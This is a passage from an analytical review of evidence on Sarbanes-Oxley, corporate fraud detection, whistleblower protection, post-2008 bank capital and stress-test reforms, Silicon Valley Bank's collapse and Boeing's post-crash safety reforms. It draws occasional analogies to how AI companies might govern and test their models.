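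Some companies avoided the rules by deregistering their shares, so that they no longer had to file reports with the SEC. Between 2002 and 2004, 370 companies did this, compared with 114 between 1998 and 2001. They tended to be small and poorly performing, with weaker accounting and boards. This makes later improvements harder to interpret, because average accounting quality will rise if the worst companies drop out of the data, even if no remaining company has changed.

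### Independent directors and what they know

Romano counted 16 studies of whether audit committees made up entirely of independent directors do better. Ten found no benefit, one had mixed results and five found a benefit. But four of the ten that found no benefit looked only at company performance. Of the 12 studies that looked at the quality of the accounts, six found no benefit, one had mixed results and five found a benefit, which is much less negative than Romano's summary.

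Romano considered three of the five positive studies methodologically flawed and suggested that the remaining positive results could be flukes. This is possible but somewhat implausible. If full independence had no effect and each study had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least five positives among 12 studies would be about 1 in 5,000. Without the three flawed studies, the chance of at least two positives among nine would be about 7%. Whether the results can be attributed to chance therefore depends heavily on whether Romano was right to discard those three.

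Coates and Srinivasan read much the same literature more favourably, and conclude that most of the evidence links more independent audit committees to better financial reporting. Both sides cite a 2002 study in which April Klein found fewer suspicious accruals at companies where most audit committee members were independent, but no relationship between accruals and having only independent members. The research therefore gives some support for having an independent majority, but little for the Act's requirement that every member be independent.

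A few of the studies in Romano's count found that financial expertise mattered more than complete independence. Congress required independence but not expertise; companies only had to disclose whether the committee had a financial expert and, if not, why not. Romano acknowledges that well-run companies may simply be more likely to appoint experts.

The Act helped researchers with this problem because it forced some companies to change their boards whether or not they were in trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the new rules to estimate the effect of adding outside directors. They found that performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where learning about it was hard.

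An early version of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) started with 2,897 companies. About 36% of them lacked a fully independent audit committee in 2000, and by 2005 this group had raised the share of outsiders on its boards by about 11 percentage points relative to the rest. The draft used this forced change, rather than changes that companies had chosen themselves, to predict performance. To measure how hard a company was to understand, it combined the number of financial analysts forecasting the company's earnings, how much they disagreed and how far off their forecasts were.

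| Estimated effect of 10 percentage points more outside directors, 2000–2005 | Companies easy to understand | Companies hard to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of assets (Tobin's Q) | 19% higher | 31% lower |

The average effect was close to zero because the gains and losses cancelled out. This may explain why so many earlier studies had found no effect.

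The size of these effects is hard to believe. The average board in the sample had ten members, so ten percentage points is one seat. The average return on assets was about 15%, so one extra outsider would have to raise or cut profitability by a fifth or more. The draft's main equation also includes how hard a company is to understand only in combination with the change in its board. If opaque companies did worse after 2000 for some other reason, such as the end of the dot-com boom, the estimate could wrongly attribute this to their new directors. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size because the direction held across several measures of both performance and information.

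This matters for any board that oversees technical work, and an AI company is close to the worst case. The results of tests on an unreleased model exist only inside the company, and it takes specialist knowledge to judge whether the tests were any good. An outsider who has neither the results nor the knowledge could approve a dangerous model or hold up a harmless one, and would have no way of telling which had happened. (Analysts' forecasts measure what outsiders know about profits rather than safety, so this is an analogy and not a direct finding.)

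One answer is to appoint outsiders who know the industry. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found less earnings manipulation at companies whose audit committees included independent directors with industry experience. Chief executives also received less excess pay at companies with more such directors on the committee that sets pay. But in AI, many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, or hold shares in one, so a strict test of independence could exclude most candidates.

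Another answer is to let the outsiders hire their own experts. The Act gave audit committees full authority to hire and pay the auditor and any other advisers they needed. A safety committee with the same power could hire its own evaluators, so it would not have to rely on a briefing from the managers whose product it was judging.

### What improved, and what nobody can establish

Financial reporting improved after 2002 by most measures. Managers used accruals less to reach profit targets. Auditors exposed 24% of the frauds that came to light, up from 6%, and the SEC exposed 10%, up from 5%. The PCAOB's inspections probably drove out some bad auditors. About half of the 1,233 smallest audit firms stopped auditing public companies, and their clients got better audits from the firms that replaced them.

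Managers used fewer accounting tricks but offset some of that gain by making more changes to actual business operations to hit their targets. Such changes can include cutting research spending or overproducing to lower the apparent cost of each unit. They are legal and an auditor can do little about them, but they may harm the company more than an accrual that inflates earnings. A safety committee that reviews one kind of test could have a similar effect if developers learn to do well on that test and neglect other risks.

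The disclosure rules also gave companies a reason not to report problems. Over three years, 733 companies disclosed a serious weakness in their controls, and 59% had fixed it within a year, which is roughly what Congress had hoped for. But only about a third of the companies that later had to make a major correction to their accounts had reported a weakness beforehand. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study by Sarah Rice, David Weber and Biyu Wu, which found that, among these companies, those that had reported a weakness were more likely to face a class action or SEC sanctions, and their managers were more likely to lose their jobs. Executives who had reported nothing could plausibly say that they hadn't known. An AI company deciding whether to publish an embarrassing safety result has the same incentive to stay quiet, unless it would be punished more for hiding the result than for publishing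 it.

Evidence is thin for one of the Act's best-known rules, the ban on auditors selling consulting to companies they audit. Most accounting research found no sign that auditors did worse work for clients who also bought consulting from them. The ban then removed nearly all the variation researchers would need to test this.

Many audits conducted under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act failed to warn of trouble before the 2008 financial crisis. Deloitte gave the investment bank Bear Stearns a clean audit report on 28 January 2008, and the bank collapsed on 14 March. One study of a large sample of banks found that auditors showed no ability to foresee trouble that short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had detected. Other studies found that banks with fully independent audit committees or auditors who specialised in banking did somewhat better.

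Despite all this work, Coates and Srinivasan conclude that research cannot establish whether the Act did more good than harm. The direct costs are known fairly well. The largest thousand or so American companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on section 404 in the first year, and considerably less afterwards. Estimating the benefits, or indirect costs such as lost risk-taking, is at least ten times as hard. To value a reduction in fraud, a researcher needs to know how much fraud there was, how much the Act prevented and how much harm each fraud does to people outside the company, and none of these is known precisely. Researchers also had no exempt large companies to use as a comparison. Scholars who began with strong views on the Act have therefore had little reason to change them.

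Companies subject to the Act were lukewarm about it. In an SEC survey of 2,901 companies around the end of 2008, 19% thought section 404 brought them a net benefit and another 20% thought its benefits equaled its costs. In a smaller government survey in 2013, 80% said the auditor's review had improved their controls, but only 30% said it had raised investors' confidence in their company.

Coates and Srinivasan recommend designing reforms so that researchers can study their effects. To decide whether to lift some restrictions on short selling, the SEC suspended them for every third company on a list of large and mid-sized stocks ranked by trading volume, then compared those companies with the rest. An AI regulator could randomise something more numerous than AI companies, such as model updates, by drawing lots to decide which ones get a full outside evaluation.

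### How much fraud goes undetected

Another problem with studies that count frauds is that they can only count the ones somebody caught, so a company that hides its misconduct well looks the same as an honest one. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gets around this by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

About a fifth of large American public companies used Andersen as their auditor in 2001. After Enron failed, all of them came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were looking too.

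1. In any group of companies, the rate of known fraud is the rate of actual fraud multiplied by the chance of detection.
2. Assume that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Their actual fraud rate was then the same.
3. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. Their known rate was then the actual rate for both groups.
4. Dividing the known rate at other companies by the known rate at Andersen's former clients therefore gives the normal chance of detection.

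The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the scandal could not have deterred any of it. Their totals imply about 51 cases of restatement (corrections of published accounts that went beyond clerical errors) among the Andersen clients, or 14.4%, and 117 among the others, or 4.9%. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.34. Auditors exposed far fewer frauds, about seven among the Andersen clients and 14 among the others, and the same ratio for these is 0.29. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that one-third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

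In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. If only one-third of frauds are detected, about 10% of large companies were committing fraud in an average year.

Step 2 holds up reasonably well, despite the doubts Enron raises. On eight measures of actual or likely fraud between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other auditors' clients. Between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly in known misconduct. Step 3 is surely false, since no investigation finds everything, but the error makes the estimate conservative. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the normal chance of detection would be about 27% instead of 33%.

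The 10% figure is less reliable than the one-third figure because it applies a detection rate from accounting problems to a broader set of lawsuits, some of which had nothing to do with accounts. Estimating the detection rate directly from those lawsuits gave 47%, which would imply that about 7% of companies were committing fraud. Companies also settled these cases out of court, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detection rate at one-quarter and the share of fraudulent companies at one in seven. Previous research put the share at between 10% and 18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

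Dyck and colleagues also calculated how effective the Act would need to be to pay for itself. They put the cost of fraud in 2004 at $254 billion and used an estimate of $19.9 billion a year for the cost of complying with the Act. If the Act lowered the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, it would more than cover its costs. That seems a small reduction, but nobody has shown that the Act achieved it.

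Poor detection makes it hard to judge a reform by its results. Suppose 90 companies commit fraud and a third get caught, so the public learns of 30. A reform then cuts the number of frauds to 60 and raises the detection rate to a half. The public still learns of 30, so the reform looks useless even though it prevented a third of the frauds. Arthur Andersen's collapse provided a natural experiment for estimating undetected fraud, but there is no equivalent for AI companies. The nearest substitute would be for an outside team to search one company's records much more thoroughly than usual and count the safety incidents the company's own process had missed.

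### Protecting whistleblowers and paying them

Employees can sometimes tell outsiders what a formal check has missed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them. Investors, auditors and the SEC, whose job was to find fraud, were not the main source of detection. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could expect a financial reward. The hope of a better reputation seemed to motivate few people other than journalists on big cases.

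To encourage employees to report fraud, Sarbanes-Oxley required audit committees to set up a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. It also let employees of public companies bring a claim to the Department of Labor if their employer punished them for reporting fraud. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Richard Moberly, 2007) found that in the first three years, employees won 3.6% of claims at the initial stage and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing before an administrative judge. Moberly blamed these low success rates partly on officials who read the Act's legal requirements narrowly, so that many employees lost before anyone had properly considered whether their employer had retaliated.

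The protection may have helped whistleblowers despite the low win rate. Some claims were presumably weak, others were settled, and the law may have deterred some employers from retaliating. But an employee deciding whether to speak up would see a large chance of a damaged career and a small chance of winning a claim, and even a complete victory mostly restores what the employee has lost.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a reward. Someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If the SEC collects $20 million, the whistleblower gets between $2 million and $6 million, which for many people would make up for a lost career. The 2009 study offers some support for this approach, because it found that money mattered before the programme existed, but it cannot show how well the programme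 has worked. Comparing payouts with Moberly's win rates would not help much either, since payouts are for successful tips and the win rates are for retaliation claims.

The two laws also encourage employees to report to different people. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who tells a supervisor. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who knows this therefore has a reason to go to the SEC first, even when a colleague could fix the problem more quickly.

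Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank fits AI safety very well. Sarbanes-Oxley covers fraud, and Dodd-Frank pays awards only when a violation of securities law leads to a large penalty. An engineer who thinks a model's safety tests were too short may have no crime to report. A company hotline, such as OpenAI's, gives that engineer somewhere to take the concern, but relies on the company to act. A reward might also have to be large to persuade employees who own valuable shares to report.

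### Later exemptions and the fight over the audit regulator

Coffee and Romano argued over the relaxation of section 404, which happened in several steps. In 2007 the PCAOB let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks and rely more on other people's work, and most companies in a later SEC survey said that year's changes had cut their costs by at least a quarter. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the auditor's review. In 2012 it gave most newly public companies up to five years before they needed one. In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to companies with annual revenue below $100 million and less than $700 million of publicly traded shares.

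The changes followed the evidence on costs, which fell hardest on small companies. There was much less evidence on what investors would lose. Small companies were also more likely to have weak accounting, and in a 2010 survey 65% of investors said they were concerned about the permanent exemption. Coffee's theory of fading attention predicts this gradual narrowing, but it explains less well why the rest of the Act, including the rules on audit committees and auditors' other work, stayed almost intact.

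Opponents attacked the PCAOB more directly by suing to have the courts strike down the board and the whole Act. In 2010 the Supreme Court left both in place, but it removed a rule that had let the SEC dismiss board members only for misconduct. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and senators dropped it. That July, the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. The board's independent income did not protect her, because since the 2010 ruling the SEC has been able to dismiss board members without showing misconduct.

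## Studies of the bank reforms after 2008

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mostly changed who checks a company's accounts. The reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis also set numerical limits on banks and had government officials enforce them. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, to write stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Regulators from many countries also agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how banks fund themselves. A major target of the reforms was banks that were "too big to fail", which a government would probably rescue because their collapse would do so much damage.

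### Capital, stress tests and plans for failure

A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts, which is the part that belongs to shareholders. Shareholders take losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it is unable to repay its depositors and other lenders. Suppose two banks each have assets worth 100, and each loses 5:

| | Debts | Capital before the loss | Capital after the loss |
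|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with little capital | 96 | 4 | −1 (insolvent) |
| Bank with more capital | 92 | 8 | 3 |

Basel III raised the minimum capital banks must have and narrowed what counts as capital. Regulators mostly measure capital against risk-weighted assets, which typically count a business loan in full and a safe government's bonds at little or nothing. A cruder measure, the leverage ratio, gives every asset the same weight. Banks whose failure would do the most damage must have extra capital.

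The second reform was the yearly stress test. The Fed invents a severe recession and estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in it. Since 2020, that estimate has helped set the bank's capital requirement. If the basic minimum is 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and the estimated loss is 3 percentage points, the bank needs roughly 7.5%. Below that level, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. These limits apply automatically, so no official has to prove the bank's managers were reckless.

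The third reform dealt with banks that fail anyway. Governments rescued banks with public money in 2008 because an ordinary bankruptcy could freeze payments and spread panic. Officials in most major economies can now take over a failing bank and keep it running while they impose its losses on shareholders and bondholders, which is called a bail-in. The largest banks must issue enough bonds that officials can write off or convert into shares, and regulators prepare plans for each bank's failure. The threat of a bail-in should also discourage risk-taking, because investors who expect to lose money will charge a risky bank more to borrow.

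### The Financial Stability Board's evaluation

The broadest assessment is the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021). The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The evaluation team came from its member institutions, so regulators were assessing their own reforms, although six outside academics commented on the methods. Large banks seldom fail, so the team looked at whether banks and investors had changed their behaviour as intended.

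Bank capital clearly increased. Under Basel III's definition, the risk-weighted capital ratios of the world's most systemically important banks rose from 6–9% in 2012 to around 14% or more in 2019. But their capital was still only about 6% of their total assets, a smaller share than at other banks.

The team also compared banks covered by the too-big-to-fail reforms with banks outside them, before and after 2012. Capital ratios rose more at the covered banks, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Basel III and stress tests had pushed up capital at other banks too. The reforms as a whole very probably raised capital, but it is much less certain how much the special rules for the biggest banks added.

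Another test of the reforms is whether they shrank the discount big banks get when they borrow. Lenders charge a big bank less interest than its risks justify if they expect a government to rescue it. The team estimated this discount in several ways, including from the price of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's default.

| Source of the estimate | Change since the crisis years | Compared with before the crisis |
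|---|---|---|
| Credit default swap prices | Significantly smaller advantage in 2012–2019 than in 2009–2011 | No significant decline |
| Gap between actual swap prices and those implied by share prices | Substantially smaller since 2012 | Still higher |
| Returns on bank shares | Smaller on average | No significant difference |
| Bond yields | No robust decline in Germany | Smaller for Canada's global banks; no sign of any advantage in the EU sample, even before the crisis |

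The advantage was largest during the crisis, when rescues were under way, so some decline was likely even without reform, just as road deaths in Connecticut were likely to fall after a record year. The pre-crisis comparison avoids this problem and makes the reforms look less effective, but it is also flawed because investors before 2008 badly underestimated how risky banks were. The Financial Stability Board itself warns against treating the decline as an effect of the reforms.

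Comparing companies within the same banking group gives more convincing evidence. In most bail-in plans, losses fall on the parent company's bondholders, while the subsidiary that holds the deposits keeps operating. Investors who believe in the plan should therefore consider the parent's debt riskier. From 2014, insuring the parent's debt became more expensive relative to insuring the subsidiary's. A change in the group's overall health cannot easily explain this gap, since it would affect both companies.

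The evaluation estimated that the reforms brought benefits worth 0.30% of GDP (about $216 billion) and costs of 0.09% (about $65 billion) across the Board's member economies. The benefits come from fewer and milder crises, and the costs from more expensive loans. The estimate is cautious in some ways, such as counting the loss of implicit subsidies as a cost. However, the model assumes that more capital makes crises less likely, so its result is not independent evidence that the reforms prevented crises.

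In its summary of the findings, the Financial Stability Board (2021) listed four remaining gaps:

- Countries had not fully implemented the reforms for winding up banks.
- Investors and officials lacked information about how a wind-up would work and who held the bonds that would absorb losses.
- Regulators needed better data on banks that mattered mainly within one country.
- Risk from lending may have moved to firms outside the banking system.

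Governments had also kept using public money to support small and medium-sized banks, and nobody had tried the new procedures in a crisis affecting many banks at once. The 2020 pandemic was not a clear test of the reforms, because governments supported borrowers so heavily that banks escaped much of the damage.

The reforms faced a harder test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the global list, nearly failed. Swiss officials had prepared a plan to bail in its bondholders, but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS and guaranteed up to 9 billion Swiss francs of UBS's possible losses. They did write off about 16 billion francs of special bonds designed to absorb losses. The reforms had given officials more options, but officials chose not to rely on the main one, the planned bail-in.

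### Market values and lenders outside the banks

Some academics doubt that banks' safety improved as much as their capital ratios suggest. Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers pointed out in 2016 that capital measured at market value had not risen similarly. Regulatory ratios use accounting values, which are slow to reflect bad news, whereas share prices include investors' expectations of future profits. The Financial Stability Board confirmed that the ratio of market value to total assets had stayed broadly stable at the most important banks in advanced economies, but replied that a successful reform would itself lower share prices by removing the profits investors expected from a government subsidy.

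That reply is plausible but doesn't fully answer the objection. A bank with low expected profits is less able to rebuild its capital after a loss, whatever the reason for the low profits. The safest conclusion is that banks became safer, but by less than the near-doubling of some regulatory ratios suggests.

In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021), the economist Martin Hellwig criticised a draft of the Board's evaluation for taking too narrow a view of capital. Besides preventing bankruptcy, ample capital reduces how much a bank has to sell after a loss. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and wants to keep capital at 4% of assets. If it loses 1, its capital falls to 3, which can support assets of only 75, so it has to sell 24. A bank that starts with capital of 10 and wants to stay at 10% would have to sell only 9. When many banks sell at once, prices fall and other banks lose money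 too. This argument implies that capital has larger benefits than the evaluation assumed.

Hellwig was more pessimistic about winding up failed banks. Important gaps remained in how to handle banks operating in several countries, fund a bank during the process, value its assets and provide government backing. Politics was another obstacle, because a minister may be reluctant to impose losses on local savers who hold a bank's bonds, even when the law permits it.

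Risk can also move to lenders that the rules do not cover. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, 2018) found that the market share of US mortgage lenders that do not take deposits nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. It attributed about 60% of the growth to heavier regulation of traditional banks and about 30% to technology. These lenders can fail without endangering insured deposits, so the shift does not simply cancel the gains. But the Board's evaluation did not examine what this shift meant for non-bank lenders, some of which spread the market panic of March 2020. An evaluation limited to banks therefore probably overstates how much risk fell across the whole system.

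### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold for Dodd-Frank's stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, as Coffee's theory of fading attention would predict. The law still let the Fed apply these standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, but in 2019 the Fed applied only some of them, with long transition periods. It had already raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion.

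Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) benefited from all of this. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

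SVB submitted a plan for its own orderly failure three months before it collapsed. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. Officials closed the bank on 10 March, and two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

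The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) blamed the bank's board first. Managers did not properly highlight SVB's liquidity problems (its difficulty in raising cash quickly) to directors until November 2022. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. SVB had also breached its board's limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which brought the reported figure back within the limit without changing the actual risk.

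Supervisors were slow too. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Yet it kept a satisfactory rating for management until August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required improvements, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Supervisors could have used their existing powers over governance and risk management even before the law changed, so weaker formal authority explains only part of the failure.

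The review linked some of this caution to a change in culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required either. In 2021, staff dropped a planned enforcement agreement about SVB's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not support it. Planned supervision hours at SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing quickly.

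The culture finding relies heavily on interviews that staff gave after the failure. Because they shared the blame for it, they had a reason to emphasise pressure from above. The fall in hours and the abandoned agreement are consistent with their account, but do not establish how supervisors would have behaved under different leadership. The Fed's inspector general separately found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and complexity (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

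### Whether the old rules would have saved the bank

The review concluded that the looser rules had weakened oversight of SVB. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, disagreed in *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, which put more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. But those conditions affected every bank, so they cannot explain on their own why SVB failed.

A better objection is that SVB might have met most of the old requirements. The Federal Reserve estimated how the bank would have done under those requirements without the 2018 law and the changes that followed.

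| Old requirement | SVB's estimated position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct losses on bonds available for sale from capital | Main capital ratio falls from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022 | Still well above the 7% needed for the minimum and basic buffer |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | 91% of the requirement in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 | Fails |
| Enough stable funding for a year | Above 100% | Passes |
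| Yearly Fed stress tests from 2020 | Never took one; the new rules delayed the first until 2024 | Unknown |

The stress test might well have missed the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall, whereas SVB lost money because they rose. The old rules would also have required SVB to design scenarios around its own weaknesses, but its managers had shown they were willing to choose convenient assumptions.

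The capital rules had a larger gap, because neither the old nor the new rules required banks to deduct unrealised losses on bonds they intended to hold until maturity from their capital. SVB's annual accounts showed about $15 billion of these losses, more than its $13.7 billion of core capital.

SVB would have fallen 9% short of the liquidity rule in December, which the blog Jabberwocking played down as a miss on one part of the rules. SVB would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets then and $14 billion more in February. Even the larger sum was only about a tenth of what customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. According to Finadium's *YPFS*, the Yale Program on Financial Stability estimated from public accounts that SVB would have had only 75% of the required liquidity and needed $18 billion more. That amount still would not have covered the run.

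The old rule could have forced SVB to act earlier. By the Fed's estimates, SVB would have fallen short in every month from March 2022, a year before the run. It would also have had to publish its ratio every quarter. Managers could then have raised capital or changed the bank's investments while customers were still calm. Or they could have avoided the full liquidity rule by keeping the bank's foreign exposure below $10 billion. The stricter rules would probably have reduced the chance of failure, but the evidence does not show that they would have prevented it.

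### What regulators have relaxed since

The failure led US regulators to propose changes in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. But concern soon faded, banks lobbied heavily against the plan, and regulators never adopted it. By June 2026 the Fed had a revised proposal. In *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, Michelle Wiener (2026) expected it to make mortgage lending more profitable for banks.

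Regulators also loosened the leverage ratio for the largest US banks in November 2025. They reasoned that a rule counting government bonds the same as risky loans could discourage banks from trading those bonds, especially when markets are under strain. The concern is sensible, but the leverage ratio is useful because it does not depend on anyone judging risk correctly.

The Fed then changed its stress tests. In June 2026, large banks' combined capital fell less in the hypothetical recession than in any test since 2020, but the Fed left their capital requirements unchanged while it worked on reforms, the reporter Kyle Campbell (2026) wrote in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. In September, its board voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and seek public comment every year on its scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms,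 takes comment on scenarios*).

The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes would improve transparency and accountability and make capital requirements less volatile. Banks can plan better if changes in the Fed's models do not cause sudden shifts in their requirements. But averaging two years' results delays the response to new dangers. If a bank's estimated loss rose from 3 percentage points to 7, the average would be only 5 in the first year. Publishing more about the test lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also helps banks arrange their business around the specific hypothetical recession used in the test.

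The Fed is also restructuring its supervision. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, explained the changes by citing a new review of SVB's failure that she had commissioned (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026). The review's preliminary findings were that Fed staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's main weaknesses (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). However, its first report mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026), so it adds little independent evidence to the dispute over the 2018 law.

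Britain has moved in the same direction. The Bank of England now runs its main stress test of banks' capital every two years instead of every year. British regulators also postponed the last part of Basel III until January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. In December 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital requirements from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. It argued that banks' assets had become less risky on average, some banks had become less important to the system and regulators had got better at measuring risk.

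Even with these changes, banks have much more capital than in 2007, and the definition of capital is stricter. Some of the changes may also correct mistakes. But they weaken or delay limits during a calm period, when the benefits of those limits are hardest to see, and regulators will not learn how much protection they have given up until the next crisis.

### Numerical limits and duties to deliberate

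A duty to deliberate requires directors or supervisors to consider a risk and use their judgement. They can satisfy it by holding meetings and writing reports, and an outsider will struggle to prove that they reached the wrong decision. A numerical limit enforced by outsiders is easier to check and harder for managers to argue their way around. The experience of the banks suggests that both the numerical limit and the outside enforcement matter.

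| | Government officials enforce it | The bank's own directors and managers enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Capital requirements: ratios rose substantially | SVB's interest rate limits: managers changed an assumption after a breach |
| Duty to use judgement | Fed supervision: many findings, slow action | SVB's board: poor information and little pressure on managers |

This helps explain why capital rose while oversight at SVB stayed weak. But the comparison somewhat favours numerical limits, because researchers can easily measure a rise in a ratio but seldom see a good discussion prevent a bad decision.

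Even a numerical limit enforced by outsiders can fail if a breach has no automatic consequence. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed a liquidity test that federal rules required it to run. The shortfall broke those rules and should have led to an order for immediate action, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of it as an "operational" problem. Falling below a capital buffer, by contrast, automatically restricts dividends and bonuses.

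Numerical limits also protect only against the risks they measure. SVB's capital ratio looked healthy because the rules left out most of its losses on bonds, and a bank's ratio does not include risks that have moved to another lender. Deliberation is therefore still needed to choose the measure, to notice when it has stopped working, and to defend the limit. Congress and the Fed, for example, removed much of the stricter regulation of SVB by changing the bank size at which it applied.

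AI companies have no equivalent of capital, a single quantity that makes a wide range of failures less harmful. A rule could still require a company to delay a model that scores above a set limit on a test of dangerous abilities. But if the company chose the test and could revise it after a bad result, the rule would resemble SVB's interest rate limits more than a capital requirement.

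## Case reports of companies that reformed after accidents

The closest precedents for AI safety checks come from industries where a bad decision can kill people. Boeing, NASA and BP each changed their safety oversight after a fatal accident, and each later had another serious accident. The US nuclear industry set up its own inspection body after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and has had no comparable accident since. These four cases are not a representative sample, because they are famous partly for whether another accident followed the reform.

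### Boeing's reforms after the 737 MAX crashes

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Congress later ordered a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, lists what Boeing changed in 2019 and 2020:

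- The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and operation of Boeing's aircraft.
- All engineers joined one chain of command under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.
- A new product safety organisation reported to both the chief engineer and the board's committee.
- The board separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, and then required the chair to be an independent director.
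- Boeing opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up.
- The board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives who compromised safety or negligently supervised someone who did.

Boeing also changed how it managed the employees who do the regulator's work. The FAA delegates much of aircraft certification to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, who inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests. They have to be willing to refuse things their employer wants. In 2021, Boeing separated the unit that manages them from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave these employees an ombudsperson.

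### The duty to monitor critical risks

Boeing's shareholders argued that the directors should have been overseeing safety long before the crashes. They sued under a Delaware rule about directors who fail to pay attention, which is separate from the lenient rule about decisions that turn out badly.

The rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid large penalties for breaking the law. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. The state's Supreme Court later described two ways of breaching this duty:

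1. The directors make no real attempt to set up a reporting system.
2. They set one up but consciously ignore it, for example by disregarding serious warnings.

Either way, the shareholders have to show bad faith, so a board that tries but does the job badly is not liable. The judge in *Caremark* thought such a claim might be the hardest in company law to win, and for two decades few got past the first stage.

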